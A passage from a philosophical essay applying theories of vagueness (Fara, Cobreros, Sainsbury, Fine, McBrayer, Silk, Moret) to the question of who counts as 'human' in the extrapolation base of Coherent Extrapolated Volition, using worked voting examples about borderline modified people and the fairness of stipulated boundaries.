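Now take a row of only four people, of whom person 1 is human and person 4 is not.

1. Person 4 is not human. By D-introduction, person 4 is definitely not human.
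2. By G1, person 3 is not definitely human. By D-introduction, person 3 is definitely not definitely human.
3. By G2, person 2 is not definitely definitely human. By D-introduction, that is definite too.
4. By G3, person 1 is not definitely definitely definitely human.
5. But person 1 is human, and three uses of D-introduction make person 1 definitely definitely definitely human. This contradicts step 4.

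The same argument works for a longer row, with more gap principles. Mara's 101 stages, from 0 to 100, need 100 of them. Fara compares the argument to holding the first member of the row in the left hand and the last in the right. Each gap principle requires the right hand to move to a new member nearer the left. In a row of four people, only two are between the hands, but the principles require three moves.

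### Replies to Fara

An epistemicist can reject D-introduction, since Mara can be human without anyone being able to know it. Supervaluationists have more difficulty rejecting it, because "Mara is human" and "it is true that Mara is human" seem to entail each other.

Cobreros's reply is to let the admissible boundaries depend on the boundary one starts from. He shows that the gap principles can then hold together by constructing a small example, which fits the row of four people like this:

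| Line | Who is human | Acceptable lines, by its standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | Person 1 | A, B |
| B | Persons 1–3 | B, C, D |
| C | Persons 1–2 | C |
| D | Persons 1–3 | D |

Lines A and B are both acceptable from A. By A's standard person 2 is not definitely human, because A itself leaves person 2 out. By B's standard person 2 is definitely human, because B, C and D all include person 2. So from A it is unsettled whether person 2 is definitely human. D-introduction fails because a statement can be true on every line that is acceptable from A without being definitely true on all of them. In Fara's picture, the right hand no longer has to move each time, because the same person can be a borderline case of both "human" and "definitely human". Cobreros likes this result because in practice it is hard to find anyone who is clearly a borderline case. Disagreement over whether the word applies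 is often better evidence that a case is borderline than any agreement that it is.

The example has a weakness, because the gap principles hold from A but not from every line reachable from A. By D's standard, person 3 is definitely human and person 4 is definitely not, so there is no gap between them and G1 fails. Supervaluationists who adopt this reply also need to explain what makes one line acceptable by the standard of another.

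Incurvati and Schlöder (2021), in *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism*, think the reply gives up the wrong rule. They regard the step from "Mara is human" to "Mara is definitely human" as central to how "definitely" works, and they point out that Elia Zardini has derived a higher-order paradox without it. So they keep the step and weaken other rules. Normally, if it is definite that *p* implies *q*, then if *p* is definite, so is *q*. They deny that this "if" statement always holds, but someone who has asserted that *p* is definite, and that it definitely implies *q*, may conclude that *q* is definite. As in Fine's logic, a step that is safe from an assertion may not be safe under a supposition, and programmers who wrote the AI's reasoning rules would have to keep the two apart wherever "definitely" appeared.

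Other philosophers reject the hierarchy altogether. Many philosophers take higher-order vagueness as a basic fact that every theory must explain, but Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, argues that it comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that there are no definite borderline cases. Some doubters cite the fact that people never talk about "borderline borderline" cases. Defenders answer that people rarely repeat "know" either, though "I know that I know" makes sense. They also note that a language teacher would not think a pupil had mastered "noonish" if the pupil recognized no borderline cases of it.

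Wright's view would remove the endless levels but would not give the builders a list. If nobody has to count as borderline, a builder could class group 2 as simply human or leave it open without making a mistake about the word. The six boundaries in the voting example would then depend on which builder set up the runs.

### Concepts without boundaries

Sainsbury thinks it is a mistake to define vagueness by borderline cases. He invents a word, "child*", which is true of people whose hearts have beaten less than a million times, false of those past a slightly higher count, and borderline for the few in between. The word has borderline cases but isn't vague, because its borderline zone has exact edges. An AI whose software marked everyone from stage 41 to stage 60 as "unclear" would be using a word of this kind.

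On Sainsbury's account, a vague word sorts things without any boundaries, as a color spectrum has distinct bands with no edges between them. He compares vague concepts to magnetic poles. Some things cluster firmly around one pole, some around another, and others are pulled without joining a cluster. The account covers species too. "Strawberry" seems to have a boundary only because there happen to be no plants between strawberries and raspberries, and Sainsbury expected genetic engineering to produce some. Mara's row supplies the same kind of intermediate cases for "human".

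It follows that there is no set of humans. For any set, each thing is either definitely a member or definitely not, and "human" doesn't divide things that way. So "Socrates is human" doesn't mean the same as "Socrates belongs to the set of humans". This is awkward for CEV, because the extrapolation base is a set. If Sainsbury is right, "human" doesn't pick out a set for the builders to find, so any base they use will be one they have made.

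On Sainsbury's account, a vague word like "red" has no boundary, but people may still draw a line when they use it. His example is a shop that puts some tubes of paint on a shelf marked "red" and others on a shelf marked "yellow", though the two nearest tubes look almost the same. The shop hasn't misused either word, because the meaning of "red" neither requires a line there nor forbids one. A critic can ask for the last tube that the shop *must* call red, and Sainsbury answers that "must" has no boundary either. He doesn't work out a logic for such words, so an AI couldn't use his account to determine what to calculate.

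The encyclopedia describes a related challenge from Fine's later work, in its 2020 version. Fine agrees that someone judging each case in a sorites series has to suspend judgment somewhere, but denies that there is any particular case where they have to. The encyclopedia compares borderline status to the bubble in a spirit level, which is always somewhere in the tube but has no fixed place. On this view, a person can be borderline only relative to a range of cases, not in themselves.

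Fine thinks nobody can deny, of any one person, that they are either human or not. But he denies the long statement that person 1 is human or not, *and* person 2 is human or not, and so on to the end of the row, because it implies a sharp cut-off. Classical logic includes the long statement, so he has to change the logic, and Timothy Williamson objects that the new logic rules out too many harmless inferences. Others object that some cases seem unsettled on their own, such as the riddle of the two-headed man. But that riddle concerns which feature matters, not how much of it, so Fine may need a separate account of it.

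A membership list with "yes" or "no" beside every name commits its makers to the long statement that Fine rejects. Adding "unclear" as a third entry doesn't help, because on his view a person is unclear only in comparison with other people.

### How far the results move

Whichever of these philosophers is right, the AI's calculation needs definite values. A program that runs the vote once for each boundary needs a list of boundaries, and one that weights votes needs a weight for each person. An AI that decided for itself who was clearly human would still have to use a definite answer in each run.

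Suppose the builders begin to suspect that group 2 is clearly human rather than borderline. If so, group 1 is clearly human too, and the two narrowest boundaries are ruled out. X then wins on one of the four remaining boundaries, by 2 votes, and Y wins on the other three. The supervaluationist's procedure still gives no answer. If the AI picks a boundary at random with equal chances, however, X's chance of winning falls from 50% to 25%.

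For an epistemicist, the doubt alone changes nothing, because the credence of 0.8 that group 2 is human already allows for it. If the builders became certain that group 2 is human, they would rule out the two narrowest cut-offs, whose probabilities add up to 0.2. The probability that X is the true base's choice would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and builders who want to match the true base would have no reason to prefer either option. A degree theorist who raised groups 1 and 2 to degree 1 and left the others unchanged would raise Y's weighted total from 531 to 537.

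Suppose there is a sixth group of 320 people, still more modified than group 5, whom the builders had classed as clearly not human. All of them oppose Z, which needs only a simple majority. If they might be borderline after all, there is a seventh possible boundary, which includes them, and on it Z loses by 700 to 720. Suppose also that the credence that they are human, or the degree to which they are, is 0.1.

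| Procedure | X or Y, if group 2 is clearly human | Z, if the sixth group is borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Match the true base | X's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.5 | Z still goes ahead, with probability 0.9 of being right |
| Require agreement on all boundaries | Still no answer | Z no longer goes ahead |
| Draw a boundary at random, with equal chances | X's chance falls from 50% to 25% | Z's chance falls from 100% to 86% |
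| Weight votes by degree | Y's lead grows from 10 to 16 | Z's lead falls from 348 to 316 |

The all-boundaries procedure is the most sensitive to the outer edge of the zone. Weighting responds more gradually, but its result depends on the number of people in each group, and a sixth group of more than 3,480 people, each human to degree 0.1, would make it reject Z. Builders who try to match the true base would do Z whatever the size of the group, as long as they thought its members probably weren't human.

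Supervaluationists could apply their own rule to this doubt, so that the AI acts only on results that hold for every acceptable list of acceptable boundaries. The AI would then include the sixth group's boundary, since some acceptable lists contain it. But the builders would then have to consider a seventh group, whose members might be borderline cases of "might be borderline". They have to stop somewhere, and whether they stop after group 5 or group 6 decides whether the AI does Z.

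## Fixing the line by stipulation or by the clear members' vote

The builders could settle the matter by drawing the line themselves or by letting the people whose membership nobody doubts decide about everyone else. Either way, they could set the theories of vagueness aside, and some philosophers think little would be lost.

### Do the theories decide anything in practice?

In "Fetal Personhood and the Sorites Paradox" (1998), Lee Kerckhove and Sara Waller argue that "person" is too vague to use in the debate about abortion. A sixteen-year-old is a person, and a moment less of development never makes the difference, so a newly fertilized egg is a person too. If we start from the egg instead, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that the sixteen-year-old is not a person. McBrayer, in *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion*, reconstructs their argument like this:

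1. A word is useful in moral argument only if it is precise or someone has solved the sorites paradox.
2. "Person" is not precise, and nobody can make it precise in a satisfactory way.
3. Nobody has solved the paradox.
4. So "person" is useless in moral argument, and the debate should do without it.

If they are right, "human" is no better off, and the builders should take it out of their instructions.

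McBrayer rejects the claim in step 1. "Abuse", "competent" and "reckless driving" are vague. If a speed is safe, so is a speed one mile an hour faster, and by that reasoning nobody can ever drive recklessly. Philosophers don't agree on what is wrong with this argument, but we still use the words to judge what people do, and we would judge worse without them. He adds that anyone who thinks the paradox makes "person" incoherent must conclude that there are no persons, and also that nothing is red, tall or bald. Kerckhove and Waller want to keep books and tables, because people can define those words by stipulation (deciding what they will mean) without ethical worries. McBrayer replies that the logical problem is the same for "book" as for "person". He is right about the logic, but an arbitrary definition of "person" may wrong someone, unlike an arbitrary definition of "book".

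McBrayer then applies the three main theories to a fetus, assuming for illustration that a fertilized egg is clearly not a person and a newborn clearly is. On a degree theory, the fetus deserves more consideration as "it is a person" becomes truer. Kerckhove and Waller had objected that someone would still have to decide whether to give rights to a being that is a person to degree 0.5, or 0.01. McBrayer thinks this objection is unfair, because rights needn't be all or nothing. He cites Norman Gillespie, who argued in 1977 that a fetus near birth has a considerable right to life, but a weaker one than its mother's. This answers the objection only if rights increase with degrees of personhood, and a theory of truth can't establish that they do.

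McBrayer uses an analogy for epistemicism in which you own a derelict building and have permission to demolish it. You know that it is empty in winter and that people sleep and play there in summer. They arrive on some day in spring, but you don't know which. You should demolish it in winter, because doing it in spring unnecessarily risks killing someone. McBrayer thinks epistemicists should be equally cautious in the middle of a pregnancy, because they know that a person begins to exist at some moment in that period.

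The analogy has two weaknesses. The owner can wait until next winter, but a fetus only gets closer to being a person, so delay makes the problem worse. Waiting won't help the builders of the AI either, because the people in group 3 won't turn into clear cases. Caution also favors waiting in the owner's case, since demolishing the building might kill someone and waiting only delays the demolition by a few months. It favors neither option for the builders, who could make a serious mistake by shutting humans out of the decision or by letting non-humans outvote them.

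McBrayer says that on supervaluationism, we haven't decided whether "person" applies in the middle cases. He suggests that a being's moral standing could depend on the share of acceptable boundaries that include it. A being that counts as a person on 500 of 1,000 boundaries would then have more standing than one that counts on only one. But that share depends on how we divide up the boundaries, just as splitting group 5 in two changed X's chance of winning.

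The theories lead to different advice about the unclear cases, but only when each is combined with a moral assumption. These assumptions are that rights increase in proportion to degree of truth, that killing a person is the worse mistake, and that every boundary counts equally. Someone could accept a theory and reject the assumption paired with it.

### Skateboards in the park

Courts face a similar problem because they have to rule on borderline cases. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott thinks that theories of vagueness have far-reaching implications for law. Stephen Schiffer concluded that they have nothing to offer law, even if they are true. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that they bear on law much less than people often claim.

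In one example, the philosopher Scott Soames imagines a judge who has to decide whether a rule against vehicles in a park covers skateboards. In one version of the case the lawmakers wanted to reduce pollution, and in the other they wanted to reduce crowding on the paths. Soames thinks that "vehicle" is undefined for skateboards, so the judge can look to the lawmakers' purpose and allow skateboards in the pollution case but ban them in the crowding case. He argues that an epistemicist judge can't do this. If skateboards already either are or aren't vehicles, as epistemicism holds, the judge must go with whichever is more likely, whatever the rule was for.

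Silk replies that epistemicists think the way people use a word fixes its meaning, and that the lawmakers' purpose may be part of how they used "vehicle". If so, the purpose is evidence about where the hidden line lies, and the epistemicist judge can also give different rulings in the two cases. Conversely, Silk argues, someone who thinks vague words have no fixed boundaries could still hold that judges must act as if the lawmakers had one exact boundary in mind and must not appeal to moral considerations. He concludes that which rules judges should follow is a separate question from what vagueness is.

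This suggests that CEV's builders should ask what the extrapolation base is for, whichever theory they accept. Arbital's reasons for including people, such as their ability to object and their presence in the future, apply to everyone in the five groups. A builder who treats "human" as undefined for those groups could use these reasons to decide whether to include them. An epistemicist could treat the same reasons as evidence about what "human" means in the instructions. However, Silk's reply claims only that, for all we know, a speaker's purpose helps to fix what a word covers. Williamson's hidden line depends on the usage of a whole community, so a small team's purposes might hardly move it.

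### What the builders have done when they stipulate

Suppose the builders' software needs a cut-off, so they put one after group 2. They include groups 1 and 2, leave out groups 3, 4 and 5, and X wins by 2 votes.

An epistemicist would say that the builders have guessed where the line is. With the credences from the earlier example, they have picked the most likely place, but there is still a 60% chance that the line is somewhere else. The builders can avoid this objection by saying that "human" in their instructions is a new technical term that means whatever they define it to mean. Then they can't be wrong about its boundary, but they are no longer using the word in its ordinary sense, and someone can ask why the AI should work for humans in the new sense.

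If other people copied the builders, the ordinary meaning of "human" might shift too. Silk discusses this possibility for judges, whose rulings might change what "vehicle" means rather than any fact about skateboards. He compares the claim that horses would have one leg if we called tails "legs", which is false because the number of legs on a horse doesn't depend on how we talk. Likewise, people might come to use "human" in a new sense that makes "Group 3 is not human" true, though nothing about anyone in group 3 had changed. The builders still couldn't use the new meaning to get out of an old promise to give every human a vote, since they made that promise in the old language.

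A supervaluationist would say that the builders' cut-off after group 2 is one of six equally acceptable ones, since all six respect every clear case. The builders haven't made a mistake about the word, but they can't defend their choice by saying that group 3 isn't human. They can say only that group 3 isn't on their list, and that the meaning of "human" allowed them to leave it off. A list with group 4 but not group 2 would have been a mistake, because it would include more modified people while excluding less modified ones.

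For a degree theorist, the builders have rounded groups 1 and 2 up from 0.9 and 0.8 to 1, and groups 3, 4 and 5 down from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0. Rounding should keep the error small, but the two ways to measure the error here favor different lines.

- **For each person:** With the cut-off after group 2, the errors for the five groups are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. With 20 people in each group, they add up to 24 votes. The cut-off after group 3 gives 28, and the others give more. So the line belongs after group 2, and X wins.
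- **For the total:** The modified people's weighted votes add up to 52. The cut-off after group 2 gives them 40 votes, which is 12 too few, and the cut-off after group 3 gives them 60, which is 8 too many. So the line belongs after group 3, and Y wins.

The winner therefore depends on whether builders aim for accuracy for each person or for the modified people as a group. They would have to choose between these aims even if they only wanted to round the degrees.

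### Whether an arbitrary line can be a fair one

A line can be arbitrary in its exact position and still be justified. McBrayer mentions an American driver who gets a $120 ticket at 66 miles an hour and nothing at 65. Nobody can explain why the limit is 65 and not 64, but it is a reasonable rule. The road needs some limit, and 65 is in the range sensible people would consider. Officials announced it before they knew who would break it, drivers can easily keep to it, and the penalty for barely exceeding it is small. A voting age is similar, and a seventeen-year-old only has to wait.

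Some of this carries over to the extrapolation base. Each of the six cut-offs is in the reasonable range, and the builders could publish their choice before the AI extrapolates anyone. But people couldn't easily keep to the rule. A woman with half her neurons replaced can't get the old ones back. If the builders announced the line early enough for people to plan around it, some patients might refuse a treatment they needed because they would lose their place by accepting it. Exclusion is also a severe and permanent penalty, and people in group 3 would lose both their votes and their protection from hostile wishes.

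Any line through a long enough row separates people who are almost identical, so that alone can't be the objection. The stronger objection is that too much depends on which side of the line people fall. Moving a speed limit by one mile an hour would change little, but if the builders moved their line by one group, everyone would get a different future. Stipulation is harmless when every line gives the same result, as in the choice about Z, but it needs a defense when the line affects the result.

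One possible defense relies on how the builders chose the line. Yudkowsky would call it gerrymandering for builders who dislike what their procedure produces to look through several satisfactory designs for the one that suits them. He allows "at least three tries" in total, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Builders who ran all six boundaries and kept their favorite would be using about 2.6 bits, and they would be choosing the winner between X and Y. Yudkowsky is more relaxed about searching for a design on which people's wishes agree, if the search is small and looks only for agreement. But he would vary how far to extrapolate people and the order of the steps, not who the people are.

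The builders should fix the line before they run anything, to guard against gerrymandering, but this is a weak safeguard because they can guess without running the AI that modified people will favor Y. They could also let someone else choose the line, or draw it by lot if a lottery has enough value of its own to justify using one.

Public trust is a problem for every method. Endicott worries that borderline cases leave judges free to do as they like, contrary to the ideal that law should guide people's behavior. Silk thinks this danger arises on any theory of vagueness. When a judge rules on a borderline case, the ruling may look arbitrary to the public whether the law had a hidden answer or none, and people may stop trusting the courts. The loser takes little comfort in hearing that there was a correct answer nobody could know. The people in group 3 would probably feel the same, so the builders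 need to give them reasons that don't depend on philosophy.

### Letting the clear members decide

The builders might prefer not to draw the final line. Yudkowsky took this approach to chimpanzees, leaving the extrapolated majority to decide later whether to admit them.

A vote still needs a starting point. Yudkowsky says the starting procedure must be "well-defined in an engineering sense". You can't ask what definition of his nonsense word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because you need a definition to know what being flongier involves. But you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more, put the question again to the person who gave that answer, and repeat until the answers stop changing. Similarly, the builders can't ask whom humans would count as human if all the right people had a vote, but they could write down a list, ask the people on it for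 a better one, and repeat until the list stops changing.

Letting members vote on whom to admit works more easily for chimpanzees than for Mara. Chimpanzees are clearly not human, so it is clear who votes in the first round. If Mara is a borderline case, it is unclear whether she votes on her own admission. Starting with only the clear members seems to avoid this problem, although "clear member" is itself vague.

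Suppose there are two votes. First, the members of the starting base decide whether to admit the remaining modified people as a group. Then everyone in the base chooses between X and Y. Suppose also that members vote on admission only to get the result they want, so those who want X oppose admission and those who want Y support it.

| Starting base | Vote on admitting the rest | Final result |
|---|---|---|
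| Clear members only | Rejected, 521 to 479 | X by 42 |
| Clear members and group 1 | Rejected, 521 to 499 | X by 22 |
| Clear members and groups 1–2 | Rejected, 521 to 519 | X by 2 |
| Clear members and groups 1–3 | Accepted, 539 to 521 | Y by 58 |
| Clear members and groups 1–4 | Accepted, 559 to 521 | Y by 58 |
| Everyone | Nobody left to admit | Y by 58 |

X wins from the three narrowest starting bases and Y from the three widest, just as with a single vote. This also happens with other numbers, because a majority in the starting base can reject any newcomers who would end that majority. So if everyone votes for the result they want, the choice of starting base still decides the winner.

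The members might also be able to remove people. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity formed one bloc and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the rest. With groups 1 and 2 in the base, supporters of X have a majority of 2, which they could use to expel both groups and win by 42 instead.

Repeating the process doesn't help, because each of these lists is already stable. Yudkowsky accepted that the starting point might affect the final arrangement, as long as people ended up with "a Nice Place to Live". That is reasonable if all the final arrangements are good for everyone. In the example, X and Y are each good according to the winners, and the losers include up to 100 people who had no vote in either round when the process begins from the narrow starting points.

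### When members would vote more fairly

The result changes if some members decide about admission on principle. Suppose that only the clear members start with a vote, and that 22 of the 521 who want X think modified people should have a say. Together with the 479 who want Y, they form a 501 to 499 majority for admission, so the AI admits all five groups and Y wins by 58. Those 22 are only about 4% of X's supporters, but they have to accept that X will lose.

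Even if everyone voted on principle, the starting point could matter. Suppose that 540 clear members sincerely think modified people don't belong, that 460 think they do, and that all the modified people think they do. If only the clear members vote, the modified people stay out by 540 to 460. If everyone starts in the base and votes on whether to remove the modified people, they stay in by 560 to 540. Under the margin condition, the clear members' view prevails from every starting point only if their margin is greater than the number of borderline people. A split of 700 to 300 would be enough, whether for admission or against it.

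The case for leaving the decision to the members is strongest when they are evenly divided over X and Y but largely agree about who should have a vote. The method would then replace a close question with an easy one, provided that members keep the two questions separate.

CEV's extrapolation gives some reason to hope that they would. It takes account of the people we wish we were, and many people who would be tempted to rig an electorate wouldn't want to be someone who does. Yudkowsky also guessed that humanity would want the AI to provide something like emergency first aid and leave most decisions about the future to people. If so, members would have less to gain by keeping voters out. But this was a guess about what people would want, so the builders couldn't count on it in advance.

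Extrapolation also gives people more knowledge, which may make them less fair. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both might accept one that follows good rules of evidence and works out the mass for itself. They will agree to this more easily before the AI has produced an answer. Extrapolated members would not have that advantage, because they would know which people want Y and how many there are.

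The builders could try to restore some of the members' ignorance. In Arbital's safety check, the AI removes certain strategic considerations from the contributors' extrapolated judgment before it counts their approval. For admission, it could remove each member's knowledge of how the newcomers would vote before asking whom to include. But the builders would have to decide what counts as strategic. If some newcomers are fanatics who want to hurt others, a member might have a fair reason for wanting to know that.

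They could also accept only general rules. Yudkowsky describes a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky says he would delete people's own names from their advice before reading it, which stops Dennis from asking for the world by name. Supporters of X could still propose that a human must have at least 60% of their original neurons, a rule that names nobody but might exclude exactly the people who want Y. Members who knew everyone's neuron counts could easily find such a rule.

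### Changing the word

All these difficulties start with "human", so the builders might look for a better word, as some philosophers have done with abortion. According to McBrayer, Don Marquis argues that killing an adult is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of a future like ours, and that abortion is wrong for the same reason, whether or not a fetus is a person. The builders could likewise ask whether Mara has a future like ours that the AI will shape, without asking what she is. But "like ours" is vague too, because there are as many small steps as before between her future as an unmodified woman, which is like ours, and her future as a program, which may not be.

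Moret proposes "sentient" and, in doubtful cases, would include every being with a "non-negligible chance" of being sentient. This handles Mara fairly well. People disagree about whether she would still have experiences with only artificial neurons, or as a program, but few would put the chance at practically nothing. She would therefore be in the base at every stage, as would the 100 modified people if the same is true of them. Y would then win by 58 without anyone deciding who was human.

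The vagueness returns in the word "negligible". Suppose a row of computer programs runs from a detailed copy of a human mind down to a pocket calculator, each slightly simpler than the last. The chance that a program is sentient falls a little at each step, and no step looks like the one at which it becomes negligible. This would be so even if sentience had a sharp boundary. The builders would have to stipulate a figure, such as one chance in a thousand, and could argue about it as they argued about neurons.

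The new unclear cases may also be far more numerous. If there were 60 simple programs near the threshold and all of them wanted X, admitting them would turn Y's lead of 58 into a loss by 2. Real doubtful cases might include insects, which vastly outnumber people. If each insect had a full vote, the boundary would matter however large the margin among the clear members. It may not be possible to extrapolate an insect's wishes into views about the future, though Moret thinks the process could work for minds simpler than ours.

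Moret also wants each new sentient being to join the base when it comes into existence. He rejects a rule that the AI should satisfy whoever will exist after it acts, because the AI could then create huge numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes. Under his own rule, the AI creates new minds only if the existing members, once extrapolated, want it to, and he thinks they would know better than to hand control to such newcomers. But a majority might create minds that share its views, and the new members would make its lead permanent. If the starting base were the 1,000 clear members, the supporters of X could do this with their 42 extra votes. If it also included the 100 modified people, the supporters of Y could do it instead.
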